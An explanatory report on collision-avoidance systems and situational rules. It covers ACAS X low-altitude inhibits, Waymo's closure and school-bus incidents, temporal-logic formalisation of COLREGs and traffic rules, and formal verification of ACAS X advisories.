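At the lowest heights where TCAS now gives advisories, it typically gives them about 15 seconds before the aircraft are closest. With a standard climb of 25 feet per second and an acceleration of a quarter g (about 8 feet per second squared), a pilot who responds in five seconds gains about 210 feet in that time. One who takes ten seconds gains about 86 feet, less than the 100 feet that would guarantee avoiding an NMAC if the aircraft were otherwise at the same height.

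The NTSB recommended that the FAA first evaluate whether lower inhibits are feasible, and require them on existing aircraft only if the evaluation finds them safe. That seems right, because the accident simulations measure the benefit of lower inhibits but not how many extra advisories they would cause in ordinary landings.

A rule based on height alone may also be too crude, whatever threshold it uses. Height is a proxy for facts that the system can increasingly observe directly, such as whether the other aircraft is on the ground. ACAS Xo, a version of ACAS Xa with extra functions, already has a more precise inhibit for visual approaches to parallel runways. The crew finds an aircraft by eye and designates it, and the system suppresses alerts about that aircraft while still giving full protection against all others. The FAA says the suppression ends automatically if the designated aircraft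 becomes part of an encounter with several threats. The low-altitude inhibit, by contrast, applies to every intruder at once. The more precise inhibit alone wouldn't have helped over the Potomac, because the advisories there were already off.

Engineers are also testing how ACAS X behaves around airports. In 2026 Reliable Robotics, a company developing uncrewed aircraft, completed flight tests under an FAA contract near Hollister Municipal Airport in California. The tests used scripted encounters near the boundary between en route airspace and the airspace around an airport, where ACAS X changes its behaviour. The company says the tests further validated this change, according to AVweb, an aviation news site. It has also given the data to two standards committees to help shape future standards. The company's account doesn't include alert rates or miss distances. The tests concerned guidance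 for remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft, so they don't settle whether airliners should receive advisories at 300 feet.

### What Congress has proposed

Two rival bills followed the collision, both mainly about equipment. The Senate's bill, the ROTOR Act, would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In wherever they must already broadcast their positions. The Senate passed it in December 2025, but it fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the House in February 2026.

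The House transportation committee approved the House's alternative, the ALERT Act, 62 to 0 in March 2026, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. This allowed the bill to go to a vote of the full House. The bill would require the FAA to set a deadline, no later than the end of 2031, for certain aircraft to carry collision-mitigation technology. It would also require military helicopters on training flights around Washington to broadcast their positions, except on sensitive missions or with a waiver.

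The NTSB had criticised an earlier version of the ALERT Act but concluded that the revised text properly addressed its recommendations. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, declined to support the bill because it didn't require a full ADS-B In system for commercial aircraft. The bill would also let some operators comply with portable receivers and tablets. The Black Hawk's crew had that kind of equipment, but it didn't help them because they couldn't hear it and were too busy to look at it.

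Better equipment would not by itself change the inhibits. FlightGlobal reports that legislation drafted after the accident would press the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X. If airliners switched from TCAS to ACAS Xa but kept the present inhibit heights, a crew in flight 5342's position would get an earlier traffic alert but still no instruction.

### Waymo's cars and the closed freeway

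A driverless car must avoid collisions and also obey traffic rules, some of which apply only in unusual situations. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

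The car blocked by patrol cars had probably detected them, since it tried to get around them. If so, its perception worked, and so did its collision avoidance, in the narrow sense that it didn't hit anything. The mistake was in planning, because a car should steer around a vehicle that has broken down but not around one that police are using to block the road. The two scenes can look almost the same to software that classifies objects by shape and position, because the difference is in what the police are trying to do.

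The cars that entered the closure may not have recognised the cones and signs, or may have recognised them but still planned a path through a gap. It is also possible that the road authority did not tell the operator about the closure in advance, or that the operator knew but did not keep its cars away. Each of these faults needs a different repair, and training the cars to brake sooner for obstacles would not fix any of them.

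Waymo had already had trouble with a much more familiar rule, that US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo said the lights and stop arm weren't visible from the angle at which the car approached, which would make this largely a perception failure. But a driver who can't see a stopped school bus's signals has good reason to wait, so planning was probably at fault too.

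The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, some of them after a software update meant to correct the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. In the US, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the repair can be a remote software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

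### Fewer crashes and broken rules

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and it depends on how well the human drivers match the cars' routes and conditions. Even if it is exactly right, it doesn't conflict with the failures on the freeway.

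The most direct reason is that an injury crash and a broken rule are different events. A car that drives into a closure and hurts nobody adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. Nor do a few harmless incidents show that the manoeuvre is safe. Suppose cars had entered closures ten times without injuring anyone. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record would still be compatible with a chance of injury as high as 26% each time, because ten entries in a row would then end without injury about one time in twenty:

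$$(1-0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

Even if such incidents did cause injuries, they might not show up in the average, as in the high-ground example. To use invented numbers, suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one at a construction closure and 99 elsewhere. Over the same distance, suppose driverless cars have ten at closures and eight elsewhere. The driverless cars then have 82% fewer injury crashes overall but ten times as many at closures.

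A regulator with such figures would have good reason to keep the cars away from closures until the company had fixed the problem, but little reason to take them off every road. California's order was broader, covering all freeways, but it did not restrict the cars' other driving. On 18 November they were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

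## How are situational rules written so that a computer can check them?

The rule "Keep out of a closed lane" is clear to a human driver, but a program can check it only after someone defines "closed" in terms of things the car can measure. If the rule covers more than one instant, someone also has to decide how long each step may take.

### Boxes of input values

The simplest kind of rule gives a range for each input of the policy and a constraint on the output. Take the rule that forbids the early ACAS Xu networks to issue "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing. With invented limits, its condition could look like this:

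| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 2,000 to 3,000 ft |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.05 to 0.05 radians (within 3 degrees of straight ahead) |
| Intruder's relative heading | 3.09 to 3.14 radians (nearly opposite) |
| Ownship speed | 800 to 1,000 ft per second |
| Intruder speed | 800 to 1,000 ft per second |

Each of the 45 networks has a single value for each of the other two inputs, so those inputs need no range. Researchers call a set of states defined by such ranges a box.

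Because the lowest score wins in these networks, a counterexample is a state *s* inside the box where the score *y* of "clear of conflict" is no higher than the score of any turn:

$$y_{\text{clear}}(s) \le y_i(s)\quad\text{for each of the four turns } i$$

A solver can work directly with a situational rule that contains only limits on numbers and comparisons between them. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such rules for the ACAS Xu networks.

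Boxes describe situations crudely. Headings wrap at 180 degrees, so "nearly opposite" needs a second box, from −3.14 to −3.09 radians. A condition such as "the intruder is faster than the ownship" compares two inputs, so it needs either an extra inequality or many small boxes. A box also describes a single instant, so this rule can't detect a policy that keeps alternating between "strong left" and "strong right".

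### Rules about time

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about a sequence of states, such as the recorded track of a ship. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

| Formula | When it is true at time *t* |
|---|---|
| **G**₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ φ ("always") | φ is true at every moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
| **F**₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ φ ("eventually") | φ is true at one or more moments from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
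| φ **U** ψ ("until") | ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true at every moment before that |

Without an interval, "always" and "eventually" cover the whole remaining sequence. A rule against the alternating turns could then be

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{left turn} \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\neg\,\text{right turn}\big)$$

which forbids a right turn within ten seconds of a left turn. It would also forbid a reversal that the encounter really needed, so its author would have to add exceptions.

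Researchers have translated parts of road-traffic law in the same way. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, split each rule into a premise about the situation and a conclusion about what the driver must do, and put any exceptions into the premise. They treat turning the legal text into a logical formula as separate from defining each term in the formula precisely enough to measure.

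The American school-bus rule shows how different these jobs can be. The formula takes one line:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{behind bus} \wedge \text{bus signals on} \Rightarrow (\text{behind bus}\;\mathbf{U}\;\neg\,\text{bus signals on})\big)$$

If a police officer waving the car past is an exception, the rule's premise includes "and no officer is waving the car past." The hard part is deciding from camera images whether the bus signals are on.

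### The give-way rule for ships

The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, are a good test of this approach because most of their duties unfold over several minutes. They also bind autonomous ships, under an international safety code adopted in 2026. Enevoldsen, Reinartz and Galeazzi (2021), in *COLREGs-Informed RRT\*, for Collision Avoidance of Marine Crafts*, summarise the main rules for two power-driven ships at risk of collision:

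- **Overtaking:** the faster ship keeps clear and may pass on either side. The other keeps its course and speed.
- **Head-on:** both ships manoeuvre so that they pass left side to left side.
- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its right gives way. The other keeps its course and speed.

A ship that has to keep clear is called the give-way vessel, and one that has to keep its course and speed is the stand-on vessel.

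Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, write all three give-way duties with one formula, adapted from Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{persistent encounter} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[t_p,\;t_p+t_m]}\,\text{manoeuvre}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[t_p,\;t_p+2t_m]}\,\neg\,\text{collision course}\Big)$$

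Here *t*ₚ is 60 seconds and *t*ₘ is 75 seconds. An encounter is persistent if it begins and then continues for the whole of *t*ₚ, so a brief coincidence of positions creates no duty. With these values, the formula sets the following timetable:

| Seconds after the encounter begins | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | The encounter must continue, or no duty arises |
| 60 to 135 | At some moment, the ship has turned at least 20 degrees from its original course |
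| 60 to 210 | At some moment, the ships are no longer on a collision course |

"Eventually" is a weak requirement, because a ship that left the collision course for one time step and then turned back onto it would satisfy the formula, although turning back would start a new encounter with a new timetable.

### Telling a crossing from an overtaking

In the formula, "encounter" stands for a crossing, overtaking or head-on condition. Each condition combines tests of where the other ship is, which way it is heading and whether the ships are on a collision course. Overtaking also requires the ownship, the ship under control, to be faster than the other ship.

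For the collision-course test, Müller and colleagues draw a protected circle with a radius of 900 metres around each ship. The ships are on a collision course if these circles would overlap when both keep their present course and speed, looking 420 seconds ahead. Overlap means that the ships' centres come within 1,800 metres of each other. Seen from the ownship, the velocities that lead to this form a cone around the line to the other ship. At distance *d*, the cone extends on each side by the angle

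$$\varepsilon=\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1800}{d}\right)$$

At 3,600 metres this is 30 degrees. If the ownship's velocity relative to the other ship points outside the cone, the ships are not on a collision course.

The tests of position and heading determine which duty applies. Suppose the ownship is heading due north and another ship, to its north-east, is heading due west at the same speed. The two are on course to collide. The ownship lies 45 degrees off the other ship's bow, so this is a crossing, and the ownship must turn right.

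Now suppose the other ship is heading 20 degrees west of north and the ownship is 28% faster. The two will again collide, but the ownship now lies 115 degrees off the other ship's bow. The COLREGs count an approach from more than 112.5 degrees off the bow as overtaking, so the ownship may pass on either side. If the other ship headed five degrees further west, the angle would be 110 degrees and the encounter would again be a crossing.

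Krasowski and Althoff prove that at most one of their encounter conditions can be true at a time for a given pair of ships. A crossing and a head-on encounter exclude each other because they place the other ship in different sectors. A crossing and an overtaking exclude each other because a ship on the ownship's right that is pointing left cannot have the ownship behind it. Without such a proof, the formulas might require two incompatible manoeuvres in the same encounter.

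### By how much a rule is met or broken

A formula in temporal logic is either true or false for a given track. Many checking methods also need a measure of how close the ship came to breaking the rule. They use robustness, a number that is positive if the track meets the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the number is the margin by which the track meets or breaks the rule.

The calculation starts with a margin for each elementary condition and combines them:

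| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two |
| always φ | The smallest value of φ in the interval |
| eventually φ | The largest value of φ in the interval |

Suppose a ship has to turn 20 degrees, but its largest turn within the permitted time is 14 degrees, which is 6 degrees short. Müller and colleagues convert every margin into seconds so that a computer can compare margins measured in degrees with those measured in metres. Their ship can turn at no more than 0.86 degrees per second, so the robustness of this step is −6 / 0.86, or about −7 seconds.

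If the ship had turned 30 degrees instead, the margin would have been about 12 seconds. If it had also left the collision course with 0.6 metres per second to spare, dividing that by a maximum acceleration of 0.12 metres per second squared would give a second margin of 5 seconds. The duty joins the two conditions with "and", so its robustness would be the smaller margin, 5 seconds.

Robustness depends only on the best or worst moment, so it leaves out much of what happened. For example, two ships that both turn 14 degrees, one at the start of the permitted time and the other at the end, get the same score for the turn.

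A positive score can also mean that the rule never applied. "If there is an encounter, manoeuvre" is true whenever there is no encounter, so a compliance rate depends on which scenarios it counts. In Müller and colleagues' randomly generated scenarios, a policy trained in the ordinary way complied with the rules 95.7% of the time, but only 78.3% of the time in the 21% of scenarios where the rules applied. Müller and colleagues therefore calculate one number for how far a track is from triggering the rule and another for how well the ship carries out its duty.

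### Words without numbers

The COLREGs require a give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action". The formula defines "early" as 135 seconds and "substantial" as a turn of 20 degrees. The researchers chose both numbers from their knowledge of navigation, and neither appears in the COLREGs. A ship that turns 19 degrees breaks the formal rule, while one that turns 21 degrees can obey it, though a sailor would see little difference between the turns.

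The numbers also have to fit together. Imagine two ships meeting head-on at 8 metres per second each. With a 420-second horizon, their encounter begins when they are 6,720 metres apart. If both wait the full 135 seconds, they are 4,560 metres apart. If each then turns right by exactly 20 degrees, and we ignore the time the turn takes, they will pass at a distance of

$$4560 \times \sin 20^\circ \approx 1560\ \text{m}$$

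This is less than the 1,800 metres needed to keep their protected circles apart. The turn counts as "substantial", but the ships are still on a collision course and must turn further before the 210 seconds are up. With only the first requirement, the formula would have accepted a manoeuvre that left the ships closer than the formula's own safe distance.

Krasowski and Althoff tuned the numbers in their rules by hand so that a ship could satisfy them. For example, a situation has to count as an encounter early enough for the ship to give way before an emergency develops. They suggest that a theorem prover might confirm that the numbers always leave a permitted course of action, but say the proof would be difficult.

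Researchers can also reach different verdicts on the same track because they define head-on encounters differently. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring ships in real time, treats an approach as head-on if it comes from within 10 degrees of the ship's own heading. Enevoldsen and colleagues mark the boundary of the head-on sector as uncertain. Suppose another ship is approaching on a nearly opposite course from 12 degrees to the left. With a 10-degree limit this is a crossing and the ownship must keep its course, but with a 15-degree limit it is head-on and the ownship must turn right.

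A court or an experienced captain applying the legal text would face the same borderline cases, so formal rules are no worse in this respect, and a written threshold at least lets others see and dispute the choice. But a proof that a policy obeys the formula shows only that the policy complies with the researchers' reading of the law, which a court might not share.

### When duties conflict

Even with two ships, duties can clash. A stand-on vessel must keep its course, but if the other ship fails to give way, keeping course leads to a collision. The COLREGs allow ships to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Krasowski and Althoff therefore rank an emergency rule first, the three give-way duties next, and the duty to stand on last. An emergency begins if the ownship, keeping its course and speed, could meet the other ship at any position that ship might reach in the next three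 minutes. The ownship must then minimise the risk of collision. Because the COLREGs don't define "minimise the risk of collision", Krasowski and Althoff could write an emergency manoeuvre but could not verify that it meets this requirement.

With three ships, there may be no such ranking. If one ship is overtaking the ownship while another crosses from its right, the ownship must keep its course for the first and turn right for the second. The COLREGs are written for pairs of ships and don't rank these duties.

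*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to rank rules without ordering every pair. "Posetal" comes from "partially ordered set", the mathematical term for such a ranking. The paper places collision avoidance above all other rules and doesn't rank giving way against standing on.

Each ship scores a possible trajectory separately on every duty towards every other ship. For giving way and standing on, the score is the robustness, capped at zero, so obeying a rule by more than the necessary margin doesn't raise the score. For collisions, the score depends on the relative speed at impact. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every duty on which it scores worse, it scores better on a higher-ranked duty.

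Suppose that in the three-ship example, keeping course scores −7 on giving way and 0 on standing on, while turning right scores 0 on giving way and −4 on standing on. Neither choice is better, even though −4 is closer to zero than −7, because the two duties are unranked and a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on the other. Any trajectory that ends in a collision is worse than both.

The best choice for one ship depends on what the others do, so Lercher and colleagues treat the encounter as a game. They look for equilibria, combinations of trajectories in which no ship can do better by changing only its own. In simulations of seven encounters with two to four ships, the selected equilibria had no collisions, but ships still broke rules. In one encounter, each of three ships had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned right and so broke their duty to stand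 on. In an encounter of four ships, the ships broke five duties, including one to give way to a fishing vessel.

Lercher and colleagues checked every broken duty and found that each was "forced", meaning the ship could not have done better on it without doing worse on a higher-ranked or unranked duty. This helps explain the breaches, but it is weak evidence that the ships behaved well, because it follows from the definition of an equilibrium. If a ship could have done better on the duty at the expense of only lower-ranked ones, it would have preferred to, and the combination would not have been an equilibrium.

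A partial ranking can also leave many equilibria acceptable. In the three-ship encounter, 102 were acceptable under the legal ranking alone. The ships' own goals, such as a short route, reduced these to 17, and a shared scoring rule selected one. Regulators could narrow the choice by adding priorities, which Lercher and colleagues prove can only remove equilibria. In a version of the encounter with a fishing vessel, ranking duties by type of ship reduced the acceptable equilibria from 92 to 50.

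The simulated ships also had an easier task than real ones. Each ship chose a complete trajectory from a finite list before the encounter began, and the methods for choosing without revealing private goals require ships to exchange proposals. Aircraft have a similar problem with several intruders. Lercher and colleagues note that ACAS X also evaluates intruders in pairs and combines the results with heuristics.

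### Conditions the rule leaves out

A rule can be precise and consistent but still dangerous because it omits something. The formula for a crossing requires a turn to the right regardless of water depth, so a ship following it near a coast could run aground on a sandbank. Krasowski and Althoff avoid this problem by assuming open sea with no fixed obstacles.

One repair is to add "and there is deep water to the right" to the premise. This removes the duty to turn where the water is shallow but doesn't specify what the ship should do instead, so a policy that kept going straight there would now satisfy the rule.

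*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) adds depth as a separate constraint. At each step, the program lists the velocities that would keep the ship clear of other vessels, using the COLREGs to decide on which side to pass. It covers shallow areas on the chart with circles and treats these as stationary obstacles. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the planned one. The circles also cover some navigable water, so the program can rule out a safe route.

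If no velocity meets every constraint, the program stops the ship. That may be the best choice, but it can break the duty to stand on, and large ships stop slowly. One simulated ship in Lercher and colleagues' study is 305 metres long and can change its speed by at most 0.0127 metres per second each second. From 5 metres per second, it would need more than six minutes and nearly a kilometre to stop.

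### Learning rules from incident reports

Nobody can list every relevant context in advance. Some omissions, such as shallow water, are obvious once someone points them out, but others come to light only after an accident. In *World2Rules*, Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026) try to extract rules from records of past runway conflicts, such as one aircraft crossing a runway while another is landing on it.

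One system first uses a language model to turn incident reports into simple facts, such as "aircraft A is landing on runway 1" and "aircraft B is crossing runway 1". A second model, which can interpret images, extracts the same kinds of facts from maps of routine airport traffic. The incidents serve as examples of conflict and the routine traffic as examples of safety. A logic program then searches for rules that match the incidents but not the routine traffic.

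The models make mistakes, so the system first runs this search on each incident report paired with one routine scene and discards any pair for which it finds no consistent rule. It then adds the remaining pairs one at a time and keeps only those that a single set of rules can still explain. Finally, it removes rules that account for few incidents.

The system produced 15 rules from 300 reports. Under one rule, two aircraft are in conflict if one is landing on a runway and the other is holding on the same runway. A person can read such a rule and object to it.

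Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 real and 10 constructed, with 44 examples of conflict and 44 of safe traffic. The rules detected 39 of the 44 conflicts (88.6%) and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines missed conflicts and false alarms, was 94.0%. Rules written directly by the language model GPT-4o scored 70.4%, and a single search without the repeated consistency checks scored 50.8%. The system performed better with more reports, and detected only 36.4% of the conflicts when it had 10.

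The test is small, though. With no false alarms in 44 safe examples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be far too many at a busy airport. The missed conflicts also show that the rules are incomplete. Wang and colleagues wrote another set of rules by hand to confirm that their vocabulary could describe the scenarios, so comparing the two sets of rules isn't fair. The handwritten rules classified every test example correctly, which means the test contained no hazard that the vocabulary couldn't describe.

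That vocabulary is the main limit on what the system can discover. Its 13 terms, which experts fixed in advance, cover matters such as landing, crossing and whether two runways intersect. No term describes fog or a controller's clearance, so the system can't produce a rule that mentions either, however many reports it processes. The rules also don't include time, so they can't distinguish an aircraft that will be off the runway in two seconds from one that has stopped there. They supply only the condition of a situational rule, and people must still decide what each aircraft has to do when that condition is met.

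## Which avoidance advice can be proved safe, whatever system gives it?

The maritime rules rest on a legal text, and researchers had to choose numbers for its vague words. For aircraft, researchers can instead base the rule on the laws of motion and allow an advisory only if following it prevents an NMAC. Whether a climb clears the other aircraft depends on the positions, the speeds and the pilot's response, not on whether the advisory came from TCAS, a table or a neural network.

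Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the situations in which each ACAS X advisory is safe, proved the result with a theorem prover, and only then compared it with the tables. This is how they found the "do not climb" advisory in run 13. They didn't expect the tables to prevent every NMAC, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close for any advisory to help (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

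### Where a climb advisory is safe

This example assumes that the aircraft are flying head-on at a constant closing speed, the intruder stays level, and the pilot responds at once. Under an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more, the pilot must accelerate upward at a quarter of g or more until the climb rate reaches 25 feet per second, and must then climb at least that fast.

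The worst permitted path is the lowest one, which uses exactly these minimums. It is a parabola while the aircraft accelerates and a straight line afterwards. If *v* is the climb rate at the start, *V* the advised rate and *a* the acceleration, the height gained after *t* seconds is

$$H(t)=\begin{cases} vt+\dfrac{a t^2}{2} & \text{if } t<\dfrac{V-v}{a}\\[2ex] Vt-\dfrac{(V-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

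Now imagine the NMAC zone around the ownship as a cylinder moving along this path. The intruder is safe if it is below the cylinder whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, because every other permitted path takes the ownship higher still. Let *r* be the horizontal distance in feet, *u* the closing speed and *h* the intruder's height above the ownship at the start. The advisory is safe if

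$$\text{for every } t\ge 0:\quad |r-ut|>500\ \ \text{or}\ \ h<H(t)-100$$

An intruder above the path is outside this region even if the path misses the intruder, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum rate.

Suppose the ownship is level and the intruder is 4,000 feet away, closing at 200 feet per second. The aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds. By then the ownship has climbed 399 feet, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 299 feet above the ownship's starting altitude.

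The fuller model adds a response delay, during which the pilot may even accelerate the wrong way. The 2015 paper allows up to five seconds at up to a third of g. In the example, this changes the answer completely:

| Pilot's response | Ownship's height change after 17.5 s | "Climb" is safe if the intruder is |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 399 ft up | Less than 299 ft above |
| After 5 s of level flight | 274 ft up | Less than 174 ft above |
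| After 5 s of accelerating downward at g/3 | 206 ft down | More than 306 ft below |

The same model applies when the system gives no avoidance advice. "Clear of conflict" is safe if some advisory issued a second later would still be safe, whatever the pilot does in the meantime within the acceleration limit.

Most encounters are not exactly head-on, but the calculation is almost the same. If the intruder's track relative to the ownship would pass 300 feet to one side, it crosses a narrower slice of the cylinder, with a half-width of √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet. In the formula, 400 then replaces 500, and *r* becomes the distance along the track.

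### Proving it for every permitted flight

The pilot can respond in infinitely many ways, and the system can change its advisory during the encounter. To cover all of these possibilities, Jeannin and colleagues used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. In outline, their theorem is

$$\text{safe region}\ \rightarrow\ \big[(\text{advisory};\ \text{pilot's acceleration};\ \text{motion})^{*}\big]\ \text{no NMAC}$$

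The star means the steps in parentheses may repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean the statement after them is true at the end of every possible run. Because a run can end at any moment, this rules out an NMAC at every moment. At each repetition, the system either keeps its advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the current situation. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and differential equations describe the resulting motion.

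The proof shows that an encounter never leaves the safe region. A situation in the region for the current advisory stays there while the pilot complies, and any new advisory has to pass the same test. No situation in the region is an NMAC, so an NMAC cannot occur, however long the encounter lasts. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that accepts only conclusions that follow from a small set of trusted rules. The puck size, accelerations and speeds are symbols in the theorem, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X with different values.

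A computer can't efficiently test "for every *t*" in billions of situations. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a second version of the region without that phrase, made of separate inequalities for the parts of its boundary that different corners and edges of the cylinder trace out. If the ownship reaches its advised climb rate before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, the inequality is

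$$h<\frac{V(r-500)}{u}-\frac{(V-v)^2}{2a}-100$$

which gives 299 feet again in the example. They proved that the two versions are equivalent. This was easier than their first attempt, which tried to prove safety directly from the inequalities.

The KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). That paper's method automatically generates the explicit inequalities from the path.

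### Advice that a later advisory can rescue

When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the ACAS X designers, the designers objected that the test was too strict. It rejected mild early advisories that ACAS X would strengthen or reverse if the danger grew.

The researchers therefore defined a second standard, under which an advisory is "safe" if following it indefinitely prevents every NMAC. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make the encounter safe.

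The test for whether a climb advisory is safeable starts with the lowest and highest paths that the pilot might fly before responding to a second advisory. It extends the lowest path with the strongest climb advisory and the highest path with the strongest descent advisory. If the intruder is far enough below the first extended path or far enough above the second, one of these follow-up advisories will avoid it, whatever the pilot has done so far.

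KeYmaera X confirmed that no NMAC occurs as long as every advisory is safeable. However, Jeannin and colleagues didn't formally prove that the system can always find another safeable advisory when it needs one.

### 648 billion situations

The run 13 tables contain scores for 648 billion states, each a combination of positions, speeds and previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues compared the advisory in these states with the regions, which took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. They counted a state as a counterexample only if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory passed. They called a state unresolvable if no advisory passed.

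Jeannin and colleagues ran the comparison under 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. The "safe" test covered only states with no advisory already in force, and they found about 15 billion counterexamples under each combination. They report about 196 billion states for this test, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The table has 33 values for the previous advisory, so it should have about 20 billion such states. A failure rate calculated from these figures would therefore be unreliable.

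The "safeable" test found far fewer counterexamples, between 32 and 899 million. This table gives the numbers, in millions, for the most and least predictable pilots:

| Acceleration the pilot may choose freely | Delays of 0 and 1 s | 1 and 2 s | 3 and 5 s | 5 and 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 266 | 100 | 39 | 32 |
| Up to g/2 | 399 | 164 | 669 | 899 |

The two delays run from the start of the encounter until the pilot begins to follow the first and second advisories.

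In the top row, slower pilots produce fewer counterexamples, even though responding slowly is more dangerous. This is because a slow response leaves some states with no good advisory, and those states count as unresolvable instead. The number of unresolvable states rises from 11.0 to 11.6 billion across the row. The counterexample count therefore measures how often the table misses a better option that the proof can confirm, not how often aircraft would collide. It also weights every grid point equally.

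### "Maintain descent"

In one safeable counterexample, the aircraft start 1,500 feet apart horizontally and close at only 90 feet per second. The intruder is 300 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship is descending at 2,000. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent.

The intruder's track passes slightly to one side, and the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally from about 12.6 to 19.6 seconds after the start. Suppose the pilot begins to follow the first advisory after five seconds and a second one after seven, and the intruder's descent rate doesn't change. The vertical gap then depends on the advisories as follows:

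| First advisory | Second advisory | Vertical gap from 12.6 to 19.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain descent | Descend at 2,500 ft/min | Shrinks from 133 to 75 ft |
| Maintain descent | Climb at 2,500 ft/min | 78 ft at first, then grows |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Climb at 2,500 ft/min | 184 ft at first, then grows |

Both follow-ups to "maintain descent" lead to an NMAC. Even the strongest descent advisory calls for a slower descent than the intruder's, so the intruder keeps gaining on the ownship. Reversing to a climb comes slightly too late. Climbing from the start avoids the NMAC because the ownship passes through the intruder's altitude while the aircraft are still far enough apart horizontally.

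This is more serious than a "safe" counterexample, because the usual reply, that a later advisory will correct the first, doesn't apply. It still depends on the intruder continuing to descend. If the intruder soon levelled off, maintaining the descent would take the ownship further away from it.

### When a counterexample is harmless

Jeannin and colleagues proved that an advisory inside its region prevents an NMAC. They did not prove that an advisory outside its region can cause one. In one of their examples, the aircraft are exactly 500 feet apart horizontally and moving away from each other, and the intruder is more than 100 feet higher. A climb advisory falls outside its region, although the ownship could cause an NMAC only with infinite acceleration.

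The safeable test is also stricter than necessary because it requires a single follow-up advisory that would work whatever the pilot does first. In flight, ACAS X detects what the pilot has done and can advise a climb in some cases and a descent in others. The assumptions about the pilot also matter, since few pilots would accelerate downward at half a g after being told to climb.

The comparison also covers only the score table of ACAS X. According to the 2015 paper, it ignores the costs that the system adds in flight, for example to account for the ground or to coordinate with another equipped aircraft. These costs could change a bad advisory to a good one, or the reverse.

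The theorem covers every value of distance and speed, but the comparison checks the table only at its grid points, not the interpolated advice between them. Even a table that passes has therefore been very thoroughly tested but not proved safe. A proof would require showing that the chosen advisory is safe throughout each grid cell and allowing for errors in the measured positions. Jeannin and colleagues left both for future work.

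### An intruder that also manoeuvres

The theorem assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The 2015 paper defends this on the grounds that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But an intruder's pilot who sees the danger may manoeuvre too, and the two manoeuvres may conflict. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

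The group that became the independent verification team for ACAS X in 2013 studied aircraft with varying vertical acceleration in *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017). In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer treat the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players make separate decisions while the aircraft move continuously. They prove that the ownship has a winning strategy, a way of flying that prevents an NMAC whatever the intruder does within stated limits.

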